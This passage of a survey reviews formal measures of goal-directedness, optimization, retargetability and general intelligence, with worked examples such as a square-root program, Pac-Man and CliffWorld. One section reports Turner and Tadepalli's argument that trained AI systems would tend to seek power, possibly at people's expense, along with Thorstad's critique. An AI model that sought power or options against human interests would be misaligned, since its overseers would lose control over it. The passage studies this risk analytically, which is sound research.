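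MEG avoids the problem of units that affects several utility-based measures. Doubling every utility halves the best β but leaves the predictions unchanged, and adding a constant changes nothing. A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores a full bit, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. The plain bits measure gives deliberate failure a score of about zero, so MEG is better at detecting it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign in front of the score when β is negative to distinguish seeking from avoiding.

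Sometimes the observer doesn't know what the goal might be. For example, someone may suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' tastes, but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. For the mouse, there are effectively only three such functions: cheese is better, no cheese is better, or it makes no difference.

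Searching over goals becomes circular again if the goals can refer to the system's own actions, because every system that acts predictably would get the maximum score for the goal of acting as it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing targets that leave out the actions, such as the mouse's position or whether it gets the cheese. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

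Leaving out the actions doesn't remove every trivial goal. Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too hot the other half, and a thermostat can turn the heating on or leave it off. A working thermostat scores 1 bit for keeping the room near 20 degrees. One that is stuck on makes the right choice half the time, so it scores 0 for that goal. But if we search over all utility functions of the room's temperature, the stuck thermostat also scores 1 bit, because "the hotter the better" predicts its behaviour perfectly. MEG compares a goal's predictions with random behaviour, not with a simple mechanical rule, so it doesn't include Yudkowsky's second condition, which the always-heads coin fails.

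Choosing a target goal also means choosing a time frame. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, it scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. Someone looking for long-term goals may therefore find evidence of them early.

### Tests on a windy grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. A wind sometimes blows it one square closer to the cliff. The scores add up over all the steps of a run, so they are much higher than the mouse's.

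A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every situation. One experiment measured how well different utility functions predicted a good policy as it was made to act at random on a growing share of its moves. As that share rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the score for the environment's actual reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero, and the score for the best utility function found fell from 26.1 to 0.09. At 10 per cent randomness, then, some other utility function predicted the policy far better than the reward it was meant to pursue.

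In the other experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four and measured an optimal policy each time.

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly falls because more policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing that reward. The other score stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A narrower goal that values only those squares therefore predicts the policy's behavior better than the actual reward does.

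With one goal square, the best utility function the search found scores lower than the actual reward. A complete search would have found one that scores at least as high, so this search probably missed the best one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method guarantees only a lower bound when a neural network represents the possible utility functions, as it did here.

These are small tests on policies whose goals the experimenters already knew. To use the method elsewhere, an observer must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough. The score can also change sharply with circumstances. For example, two policies that differ only in their first move may get very different scores if that move leads them to spend the rest of the run in different places.

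### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explaining a system by a goal with explaining it by a mechanical rule, a comparison that MEG leaves out. It starts from three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" leaves its curved path unexplained, and physics predicts the path more easily. For a thermostat, "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, represented in the paper by a neural network from the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

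The experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its last move and what is in front of it determine its next move. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, which makes about 280 trillion possible devices. If the triangle is an agent, it has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it, except for an unknown share of mistakes. The observer starts by treating the two hypotheses as equally likely, calculates how probable the observed path is under each, and updates using Bayes' rule. The table gives the results as description lengths in bits, with a shorter length meaning a more probable hypothesis.

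| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Turning at each wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device (92 per cent) |

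The verdicts depend on which descriptions the observer allows. The path that changes direction is attributed to an agent only because the observer allowed for a change of goal. Without that allowance, the agent description takes 132.9 bits and the observer favours a device. Listing the 100 moves of the random path takes 200 bits, and neither the agent nor the device description is shorter. The observer still ends up 92 per cent sure that a device produced the path, because agent and device are the only options.

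The probability that a system is an agent also does not measure how goal-directed it is. The odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1 for the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, and about 98,000 to 1 for the one that takes nearly twice as many steps as it needs. The second triangle pursues the goal less efficiently, but its longer path provides more evidence.

Devices are harder to distinguish from agents if a device can be any computer program. "Work out the best action for this goal and take it" is itself a program, so any agent can be described as a device by adding that one instruction. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing computing time, which counts against a device that plans. But the agent description is not penalized for planning, so everything may then look like an agent. Their remedy is to increase the penalty for stating a goal, for example by counting its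 length twice.

### Counting the goals that a policy serves

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how often a policy would turn up as the best way to pursue a goal chosen at random. They draw random reward functions, find an optimal policy for each, and compare the results with policies drawn at random:

goal-directedness = probability of getting the policy from a random reward function ÷ probability of getting it by picking a policy at random

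With ten situations and four possible actions in each, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, fixed policies. If a particular policy comes from one random reward function in 10,000, its score is about 105. Contrived goals have little effect on the score, because reward functions that happen to suit one odd policy are only a tiny share of all reward functions. One variant puts rewards in only a few places, which should favour policies that plan further ahead.

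Checking every reward function is impractical, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to distinguish policies that came from reward functions from random ones. If a classifier assigns a 90 per cent probability that a policy came from a reward function, the score is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. In 10,000 small artificial environments, the best clue was whether the policy stayed in place. Policies that came from reward functions stayed in place less often and tended to pass through places with more exits. But in environments with little structure, the optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones, so a classifier has little information to distinguish them.

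They also tried the method on a simulated taxi that has to pick up and deliver a passenger. The classifier rated policies trained for this job as goal-directed, as they had hoped. But when they randomly changed some of the actions in those policies that kept the taxi in place, the rating went up. This surprised them, and they call the taxi tests inconclusive. The rating may have risen because the classifier had mostly learned to detect movement.

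Xu and Rivera's score and MEG measure different things. A system that skilfully pursues one peculiar goal can score high on MEG, because that goal predicts its behaviour well, but it will score low on Xu and Rivera's measure if its behaviour suits few other goals.

Xu and Rivera also describe a 2023 definition by Vanessa Kosoy that is closer to Yudkowsky's test. Roughly, for each goal, it takes the length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the system does, and subtracts the length of the goal's description. The system's score is the largest such difference. A coin that always lands heads scores about zero, because a program that always outputs heads is about as short as the goal. The goal of behaving exactly as the system does also gives about zero, because stating it takes as long as writing the program. The definition handles both cases, but applying it requires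 searching through all possible utility functions, so it is of little practical use so far.

### Separating wants from mistakes

Most of these methods assume something about the mistakes a system makes. MEG's models, for example, make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't work out which assumption is right from behaviour alone. They divide whatever produces behaviour into a reward function, which represents the system's goals, and a planner, which is everything that turns those goals into actions, including biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, which many combinations of reward function and planner could produce. For example, there are at least four explanations for the mouse going to the cheese 75 per cent of the time.

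| What the mouse wants | How it turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| Cheese | Usually chooses the better side |
| To avoid cheese | Usually chooses the worse side |
| To move exactly as it does | Always chooses the best move |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever it wants |

Watching for longer won't tell us which of the four explanations is right, because they all predict the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer knows what the system would do in every situation.

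The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Any explanation of the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The last two explanations in the table are that description plus a line or two of code, so they are close to the minimum length. The second explanation is the first with the signs reversed in both columns, so it is almost exactly as simple.

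Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably longer. For a human being, it would have to include the size of every bias. For example, experiments show that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, so a full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and with the long failure to find a simple method.

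One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so the correct explanation could be the shortest program in a language designed for the purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their result holds for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or choosing the largest of several numbers.

Another objection is that people infer each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They propose finding a minimal set of such assumptions and building it into the inference method.

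The most common assumption is that people choose well apart from random errors. This works as long as the errors are random, but someone who underestimates the walk to the station and misses the same train every Monday will look like someone who prefers the later train. Another approach treats apparent biases as shortcuts that made sense for a brain with limited computing power in the conditions where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard to do in practice and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly evolution's goals.

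How much this problem matters depends on how the attributed goal will be used. Any of the four explanations will do for predicting the mouse, but someone who wants to help it needs to know whether to bring cheese or take it away, and MEG gives both goals the same score. The choice of explanation also affects comparisons of effectiveness, since the mouse is a mediocre cheese-seeker under the first explanation and flawless under the third. The description-length test can't settle the question either, because "it wants to win and plays well" is about as long as "it plays just like a strong player who wants to win, but wants nothing" and makes the same predictions.

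### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to what happens. An observer has to make a choice before checking any of these. The boundary of a person using a stick may or may not include the stick. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if adapting means changing the rule. To decide whether something has a goal, the observer needs some principle for rejecting claims such as that a rock wants to be taken for a rock.

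MacDermott and colleagues give the example of an earlier method for finding agents, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which requires the observer to label some variables as "mechanisms". The method identifies the mouse as an agent only with those labels, although the models with and without them describe essentially the same situation. MEG doesn't need the labels, but it still depends on the choice of decisions and targets.

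Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that Dennett's criterion could become a rule to prefer the frame that predicts or explains the most. The question of boundaries comes up again with groups, since an observer could treat a team of twenty builders as one agent or as twenty. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which cites Abel and colleagues, is about agency in groups.

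A goal-directedness score depends on the frame, but it isn't arbitrary. Two people who use the same frame will agree on the score, just as two people who measure a train's speed against the track will agree on the speed. To share a frame, they have to agree on where the system ends, which of its actions count as decisions, which outcomes could be its goals, and whether the alternative to a goal is random behaviour or a mechanical rule. The stuck thermostat scores a full bit against random behaviour, but the mechanical rule "always on" describes it just as well without any goal.

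## Staying on target and being given a new one

A system can be flexible about how it reaches its target or about which target it pursues. William James illustrated the first kind in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and get no further. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way round. Romeo can change his path while keeping the same goal, which the filings can't do. The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later called this variety of routes "plasticity" and treated it as a sign of goal-directed behaviour.

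Romeo is flexible in the second way too. At the start of the play he pines for Rosaline, and after one party he pursues Juliet with the same energy.

Robustness and retargetability are two kinds of flexibility, and some systems have only one. A player piano is retargetable because it reads its tune from holes in a paper roll, so changing the tune takes a few seconds. But it isn't robust, because if the paper tears, it plays a wrong note and carries on. A tree is robust because it grows back after losing a branch, but nobody can easily make it grow into something else.

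### Flint's definition and three measures

*The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to reach a small target set from a larger set of starting states, called its basin of attraction, despite disturbances. The target set may contain one state or many, such as all the shapes a full-grown tree could have.

Every basin has an edge, and Flint says a system pushed over it "dies". Every real system also eventually runs out of power. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only where the system is heading up to some fixed time.

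The essay then proposes three ways to compare optimizing systems:

- Robustness is the number of different ways in which someone can disturb the system, and how far in each, before it stops heading for its target. A self-driving car may still arrive if someone moves it to another spot on the road, but not if someone alters critical code in its memory.
- Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality.
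- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells can send the robot's vase to another shelf.

None of these properties has a formula. Measuring robustness alone takes at least two numbers, one for how many kinds of disturbance a system survives and one for how large those disturbances can be. There is no rule for ranking a system that survives small disturbances of a thousand kinds against one that survives large disturbances of ten kinds.

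### A program that finds square roots

The essay's first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2, about 1.414, by gradient descent. This method repeatedly moves an estimate a small step downhill. Here the height at x is (x² − 2)², which is zero at the two square roots of 2, one positive and one negative, and greater than zero everywhere else. The slope is 4x(x² − 2) and the step size is 0.001, so each step works out as:

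new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) = x × (1.008 − 0.004x²)

The program starts with an estimate of 1, and its next estimate is 1.004. Close to the root, each step removes 1.6 per cent of the remaining error, so the error halves about every 43 steps. The program stops when the slope is almost zero, after roughly 1,300 steps.

If someone overwrites the estimate with 10 while the program is running, the next two steps bring it to 6.08 and 5.23, and it continues down to 1.414. As Flint points out, this is unusual, since most programs crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites an important variable.

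Flint also says that the first estimate can be any number whatsoever, but the formula shows that this isn't true.

| First estimate | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The slope is zero, so the program stops at once and returns 0 |
| 1 | The estimate rises to 1.414 |
| −1 | It falls to −1.414 |
| 16 | It jumps to −0.256, then falls to −1.414 |
| 22 | It jumps to −20.4, then to 13.5, then falls to 1.414 |
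| 23 | It jumps to −25.5, 40.5, −225 and so on until the program crashes |

The edge of the basin is at the square root of 502, about 22.4. An estimate that starts there would jump between 22.4 and −22.4 forever, and one that starts further out would make a bigger jump each time. A step size ten times smaller would move the edge out to about 70.7, but the program would take about ten times as many steps to finish.

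Inside the edge, whether the program succeeds depends on which square roots we count as the target. It reaches one of the two roots from nearly every start, but if only the positive root counts, the basin has gaps. Starts between 0 and about 15.9 lead to the positive root, starts from there to about 21 lead to the negative one, and starts just above 21 lead to the positive one again. Overwriting the estimate with −10 during a run would also change the answer to −1.414. The essay's main point still holds, because the program recovers from a wide range of disturbances, but the range is limited and we can calculate it.

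Editing one character retargets the program. Changing the subtracted 2 in the slope formula to a 3 makes the program find the square root of 3, about 1.732. In standard text encoding, the two characters differ by a single bit. The new program is as robust as the old one, with its edge still at about 22.4, and it is slightly faster, removing 2.4 per cent of the error at each step. The program also calculates the height (x² − 2)² but never uses the result, so changing the subtracted 2 there has no effect.

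The range of targets the program can reach is also limited. When it searches for the square root of a number c, each step near the root multiplies the error by 1 − 0.008c. For c = 100 that factor is 0.2, and the estimate settles quickly. For c = 300 it is −1.4, so the estimate overshoots by more each time and never settles. The program can therefore find square roots of numbers up to 250, and would need a smaller step size for larger ones.

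### Balls, trees and satellites

The table shows how several of the essay's other examples compare on the three measures.

| System | Disturbances it can take | Separate optimizer? | How to give it a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Changes of position and speed | No | Reshape the valley |
| Ball with a robot | These and many obstacles, but few changes to the robot | Yes, the robot | Change a few memory cells |
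| Tree | Loss of leaves, branches or even the trunk | No | Change the genes in every cell |
| Satellite under gravity alone | None | No | It has no target to change |
| Water in a capped bottle | None that let water out | No | It has no target to change |
| Person earning money | Many setbacks | Only roughly | Persuade the person to want something else |

The ball recovers from a push, but it stops if someone turns it into a cube or builds a barrier across the slope.

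Suppose a robot has the job of getting the ball to the bottom. It can lift the ball over the barrier, so the combined system is more robust than the ball alone. The system also has new weaknesses, because cutting a wire or altering one bit of critical code can disable the robot. A similar change could reverse a sign in the robot's calculations and make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley.

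This last case shows a tension between two of the measures. A change that sends the ball to the top is a failure for someone who wants it at the bottom, but a success for someone measuring retargetability. A system that is easy to retarget is therefore easy to retarget by accident, unless its designers separate instructions from disturbances, for example by requiring a password to change the destination.

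The tree is harder to divide into parts. *The ground of optimization* argues that the tree's DNA isn't the optimizer, even though it stays the same while the rest of the tree changes. Every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and DNA does nothing without the cell around it and the tree's supply of water, energy and nutrients. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it isn't the optimizer either, because it isn't at work in the growth of this one.

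The essay rates the tree's retargetability as intermediate because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same genetic change in all its cells. That is true of a grown tree, but one change would have been enough when the tree was a single cell, so retargetability can depend on when someone makes the change.

Under gravity alone, a satellite pushed out of its orbit has no tendency to return to it. A push that adds one metre per second to the speed of a satellite 400 kilometres up raises the far side of its orbit by about 3.5 kilometres. Flint therefore says that a satellite is not an optimizing system. Later, though, the essay uses a satellite in orbit as its example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into and keeps repeating. The first claim is correct for gravity alone, since the satellite stays in whichever orbit it was last pushed into.

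At 400 kilometres, thin air slows a real satellite until it falls, so it reaches the target "down from orbit" from many starting points, much like the ball. If it has thrusters and a control system that corrects its course, its target is the chosen orbit. Whether a satellite stays on target depends on which parts and forces we include and which target we have in mind.

### Bottle caps and livers

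Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, proposed two test cases for definitions of optimization. The first is a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules inside the bottle, a tiny share of all the places they could be. The cap might therefore count as an optimizer under a definition based only on how improbable the result is.

A bottle of water isn't an optimizing system under Flint's definition. The water has to start inside the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin. Spilled water doesn't tend to go back in, so the basin can't be widened to include it. A dehumidifier in the same room would be an optimizing system, since water from anywhere in the air tends to end up in its tank.

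But a plastic cap does count as an optimizing system in another respect, because it springs back into shape after a slight squeeze. A metal bar that is hot at one end also counts, because it tends towards an even temperature. The definition covers many dull systems like these, and it distinguishes them from interesting ones only by how robust they are or how easily they can be retargeted.

The second test case is the liver of a person who is trying to make money. The person would soon stop if their liver failed, which raises the question of whether the liver is optimizing their income. *The ground of optimization* treats this as a bad question, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it.

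Filan himself thought a liver clearly optimizes for some things, such as keeping conditions in the body steady, but not for income. A simple test supports him. If the person's income falls, they may look for extra work, but the liver does nothing to correct the loss. If their blood sugar falls, the liver releases more sugar. Disturbing one quantity at a time can show what a part helps to correct, even if we can't say which part of the whole is "the optimizer".

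### Small patterns in the Game of Life

It is possible to check every disturbance in a small artificial world, but not in a large physical system. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), by Krakovna and colleagues, applies these ideas to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

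A square of four live cells never changes if left alone. If we remove any one of them, the gap has three live neighbours, so the cell comes back at the next step. Three live cells in a row are more fragile. Left alone, they alternate forever between a horizontal and a vertical line, but if we remove any one of them, the other two die at the next step.

The block's robustness is narrow. If we remove two of its cells, the rest die. If we add one live cell next to any side, the whole pattern disappears within four steps. If we add a cell diagonally off a corner, the pattern becomes a different stable shape, called a boat, at the next step. This looks like retargeting by changing a single cell, but the boat is less robust than the block. Removing the cell at its one square corner leaves another stable shape, so the cell never comes back.

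### Known attractors and one-step solvers

In a review of *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy objected that the definition isn't new. Mathematicians who study how systems change over time already use "attractor" for a set of states that a system tends towards from a range of starting states. Flint acknowledges the connection. Kosoy added that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant, because a system that remains in its basin after a push will still reach the target.

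This is correct for a single push but not for a repeated one. Suppose someone adds 0.001 to the square-root program's estimate after every step. No single addition moves the estimate near the edge of the basin, but together they make it settle at about 1.473 instead of 1.414. We therefore have to test a system under steady interference to find out how it responds.

Kosoy's more serious objection was that the definition leaves out learning. In her view, an agent is an optimizer that also learns, so it can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The definition puts bacteria spreading through a population, or runaway global warming, in the same class as an intelligent machine, although the machine calls for very different precautions. Flint might reply that agents were meant to be only a subset of optimizing systems, but as Kosoy noted, the essay doesn't explain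 what sets that subset apart. A robot that gets a ball over one unexpected barrier is more robust than a ball, but we can't infer much from this about how it would do in an unfamiliar valley.

The definition also sets no minimum for how much smaller the target must be than the basin. If we measured the difference in bits, a program that only sets a variable to zero would score higher with a longer variable, just as the number-printing program scored higher with a wider printer. This comparison also needs an agreed way of describing the possible states.

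Some goals have no set of target states. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, for example, never reaches a speed that is fast enough. Replacing the target with a preference ordering would solve this, and a system would then count as optimizing if it kept moving up the ordering despite disturbances. Flint worried that some ordering fits almost anything a system does, a problem that description lengths are meant to address.

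John Wentworth objected that some methods of optimization don't move towards anything. To find the x that minimizes x² − 6x + 10, a program can set the slope, 2x − 6, to zero and solve for x, which gives 3. It doesn't start with an estimate and gradually improve it. One could reply that the computer as a whole does move towards the answer, since its memory could hold almost anything beforehand and holds a 3 afterwards. But the program still lacks the robustness that interested Flint. If someone changes the 6 to an 8 before the program divides it by 2, the program returns 4 and nothing corrects the error.

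The example is useful for comparing the measures. The one-step solver hits as small a target as gradient descent would, so the two score the same in bits. It is also easy to retarget, by changing the 6 in the original problem, but its robustness is poor. Wentworth's objection is therefore a reason not to use robustness to decide what counts as optimization, though robustness can still be measured as one quality among several.

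### Counting the settings that favour each outcome

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) formally define retargetability in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They start with a decision-maker that has adjustable settings, such as the utilities it assigns to outcomes, and examine the effect of rearranging those settings.

Their first example comes from the video game Pac-Man. Going left leads to a ghost, which kills the player, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders, and the player picks the outcome with the highest utility.

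| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

A decision-maker is retargetable from the ghost to the fruit if some fixed rearrangement turns every setting that favours the ghost into one that favours the fruit. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry does this, turning the first row into the third and the second into the fourth.

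The theorem follows by counting. The swap pairs each ghost setting with a different fruit setting, so there are at least as many fruit settings as ghost settings. Swapping the ghost and the apple gives two more fruit settings, which don't overlap with the first two, so there are at least twice as many fruit settings as ghost settings. In general, if n such rearrangements give results that never overlap, at least n times as many settings favour the second group of outcomes as favour the first.

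The player doesn't have to choose well. If it always picks the outcome with the lowest utility, it still chooses the ghost in two cases out of six. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a player whose only setting is a number from 1 to 6. It goes to the ghost if the number is 1 and to the fruit otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to the fruit. Their example of a decision-maker that isn't retargetable is a "stubborn" one that goes to the ghost whatever its settings are.

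The formal definition differs from the everyday idea of retargetability in several ways. A player that picks at random counts as retargetable from the ghost to the fruit, because it is more likely to get fruit in every setting, which leaves no ghost settings to convert. A player that always picks the apple counts for the same reason, although nobody can give it a new target. Being retargetable in one direction also doesn't imply being retargetable in the other. The player in the table isn't retargetable from the fruit to the ghost, because it has four fruit settings and only two ghost settings, so each fruit setting can't turn into a different ghost setting. Finally, the definition ignores how large a change is, which Flint's version was meant to capture.

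Having more options isn't enough to guarantee the result. Suppose going left leads to the ghost, while going right offers two gambles, a 70 per cent chance of the cherry and a 30 per cent chance of the apple, or the reverse. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 in some order, and the player maximizes expected utility. The player chooses the ghost when it is worth 10, and also when it is worth 9, because the better gamble then has an expected utility of only 7. The player therefore goes left in four of the six possible orderings, even though there are more options on the right. The theorem requires the larger group of options to contain copies of the smaller one, which here would mean outcomes the player can get for certain.

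### From games to seeking power

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player explores a temple. They consider systems trained to play it by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape the system's behaviour. The player can end on many more screens if it leaves the first room than if it stays there. A player that could reach any of these screens and picked the one with the highest reward would therefore leave the room under the great majority of ways to rearrange the rewards among the screens.

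A real training method also has to explore well enough to get out of the game's first room. DQN, a well-known method, doesn't, so no choice of rewards can retarget it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore, a method designed for exploration, probably can be retargeted to them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore suggest that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, though this is speculation and not part of the theorem.

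They use "power" to mean the ability to reach many outcomes, so a player that stays alive has more power than one that doesn't. They conclude that sufficiently advanced training would, for most choices of reward, produce systems that seek power, perhaps at people's expense. They add that the results don't prove this will happen. The conclusion may not apply, or may not be worrying, if the system's goals align with human interests, if its decisions aren't retargetable, or if they are retargetable only over immediate actions and not final outcomes.

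Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counts of this kind are little help in predicting what any particular system will do. He mainly criticizes an earlier theorem by Turner and others (2021), but he expects many of his points to apply to its extensions. In his example, someone who sees an old lady trying to cross the street values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most rearrangements of the values would produce some kind of criminal. But adding those options doesn't make the person any more likely to become a criminal, because people don't get their values at random.

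Thorstad also imagines replacing the single "shut down" outcome with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. A system that enters Dreamland can move between its states, for example by counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most systems would go there. Anyone who accepts this conclusion would have an easy way to make such systems harmless. One could object that a sophisticated system would see Dreamland as much the same as being shut down, but then one can no longer rely on counting states.

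The same thing happens in Pac-Man. If the game distinguished ten ways of being caught by the ghost, there would be ten deaths and two fruits. If all twelve outcomes had different utilities, a death would have the highest utility in ten-twelfths of the rearrangements. The theorem would still hold, but being caught would now be optimal more often than avoiding the ghost.

Thorstad's objection shows that a share of rearrangements isn't a probability, not that the theorem is wrong. To turn that share into a probability, we would need to know which goals a training method tends to produce, and neither the 2021 model nor a list of permuted utilities contains that information. Thorstad adds that power in this sense is compatible with harmless aims, since a system could want more options to save whales or drink green tea.

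### Whether it is still the same system

Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the system it produces. A training process may be easy to retarget even if each finished system is hard to retarget. Before we can say how many goals can be reached, we have to decide whether we are describing the training process or the finished system.

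Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed this with Flint in the comments on Flint's essay. Shah suggested that a task is an environment and a target, and that an object solves the task if adding it to the environment creates an optimizing system for that target. The object's generality then depends on how many tasks it solves, how varied they are, and how well it solves them.

Flint replied that the object needs some information about the target. A robot might be able to take a vase to many places, but only after someone enters the coordinates in its memory. Strictly speaking, this puts a slightly different robot into the environment for each task. He suggested measuring a function that takes a goal and returns an agent for it, rather than measuring any single robot. Shah had imagined that the task would include instructions, which the same robot could read each time.

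The two approaches often lead to the same result, but they draw the system's boundary in different places. The square-root program has one target as written. If we rewrite it to ask the user for a number, it has a target for every number up to 250 without anyone changing the code again. If we include a programmer who can edit it, the range is far wider, but most of the credit should go to the programmer. Typing a new request to a language model is like typing a new number into the rewritten program, while retraining a learning algorithm for another game produces a different player each time.

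Flint's function also needs some limit, since a department store could be described as a function from goals to machines. Someone who wants toast gets a toaster and someone who wants clean clothes gets a washing machine, but this doesn't make the toaster retargetable. One proposal on LessWrong is to compare how much text it takes to describe the change to the existing system with how much it takes to describe a new system from scratch. Changing a 2 to a 3 in a program takes one character, while writing the program again takes a few hundred. Describing how to turn a toaster into a washing machine would take almost as much text as describing a washing machine from scratch.

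That proposal was meant to define an optimizer. A reader objected that it would exclude a chess program full of hand-written chess knowledge, because the program would be of little help to someone who wanted to play Go. The comparison seems to work better as a measure of retargetability, since such a program is hard to adapt to other uses, however well it plays chess.

Shah also noted that he might be capable of locking puppies in cages but wouldn't do it, so someone who watched only his behaviour couldn't tell that he was able to. In the same way, an observer can't tell a system that refuses a goal from one that is unable to reach it. Anyone designing a fair test of a system's range therefore has to specify whether the tester may change what the system is trying to do or may only ask it to pursue a goal.

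## Success across many environments

Legg and Hutter measure generality across every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Most disputes about their measure concern the weights, because changing them can reverse the ranking of a specialist and a generalist.

### One score for all environments

In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's score is:

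universal intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. Total reward in any environment is capped at 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

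Even very simple environments can reveal differences between agents. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can go up or down, and it earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. An agent that only keeps track of which action has brought the best rewards will miss the pattern, but one that also remembers its last action can find it. In another example, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then earn a much larger one by sliding down. An agent that looks only one step ahead will stay at the bottom.

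The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward. When the navigator robot is sent to the pharmacy instead of the laboratory, it is therefore in a new environment, even though the building is the same. The score combines the range of goals an agent can reach with the range of surroundings it can cope with.

The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to learn, like the player in the coin game who keeps count of the results. Kosoy therefore considers her view of agency as optimization plus learning to be implicit in the measure.

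Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. With these weights, agents that look for simple patterns first do better on average.

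More intelligent agents can still do worse in particular cases. In one example, a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player will be saying yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want to credit the sensible player, so they average over many environments.

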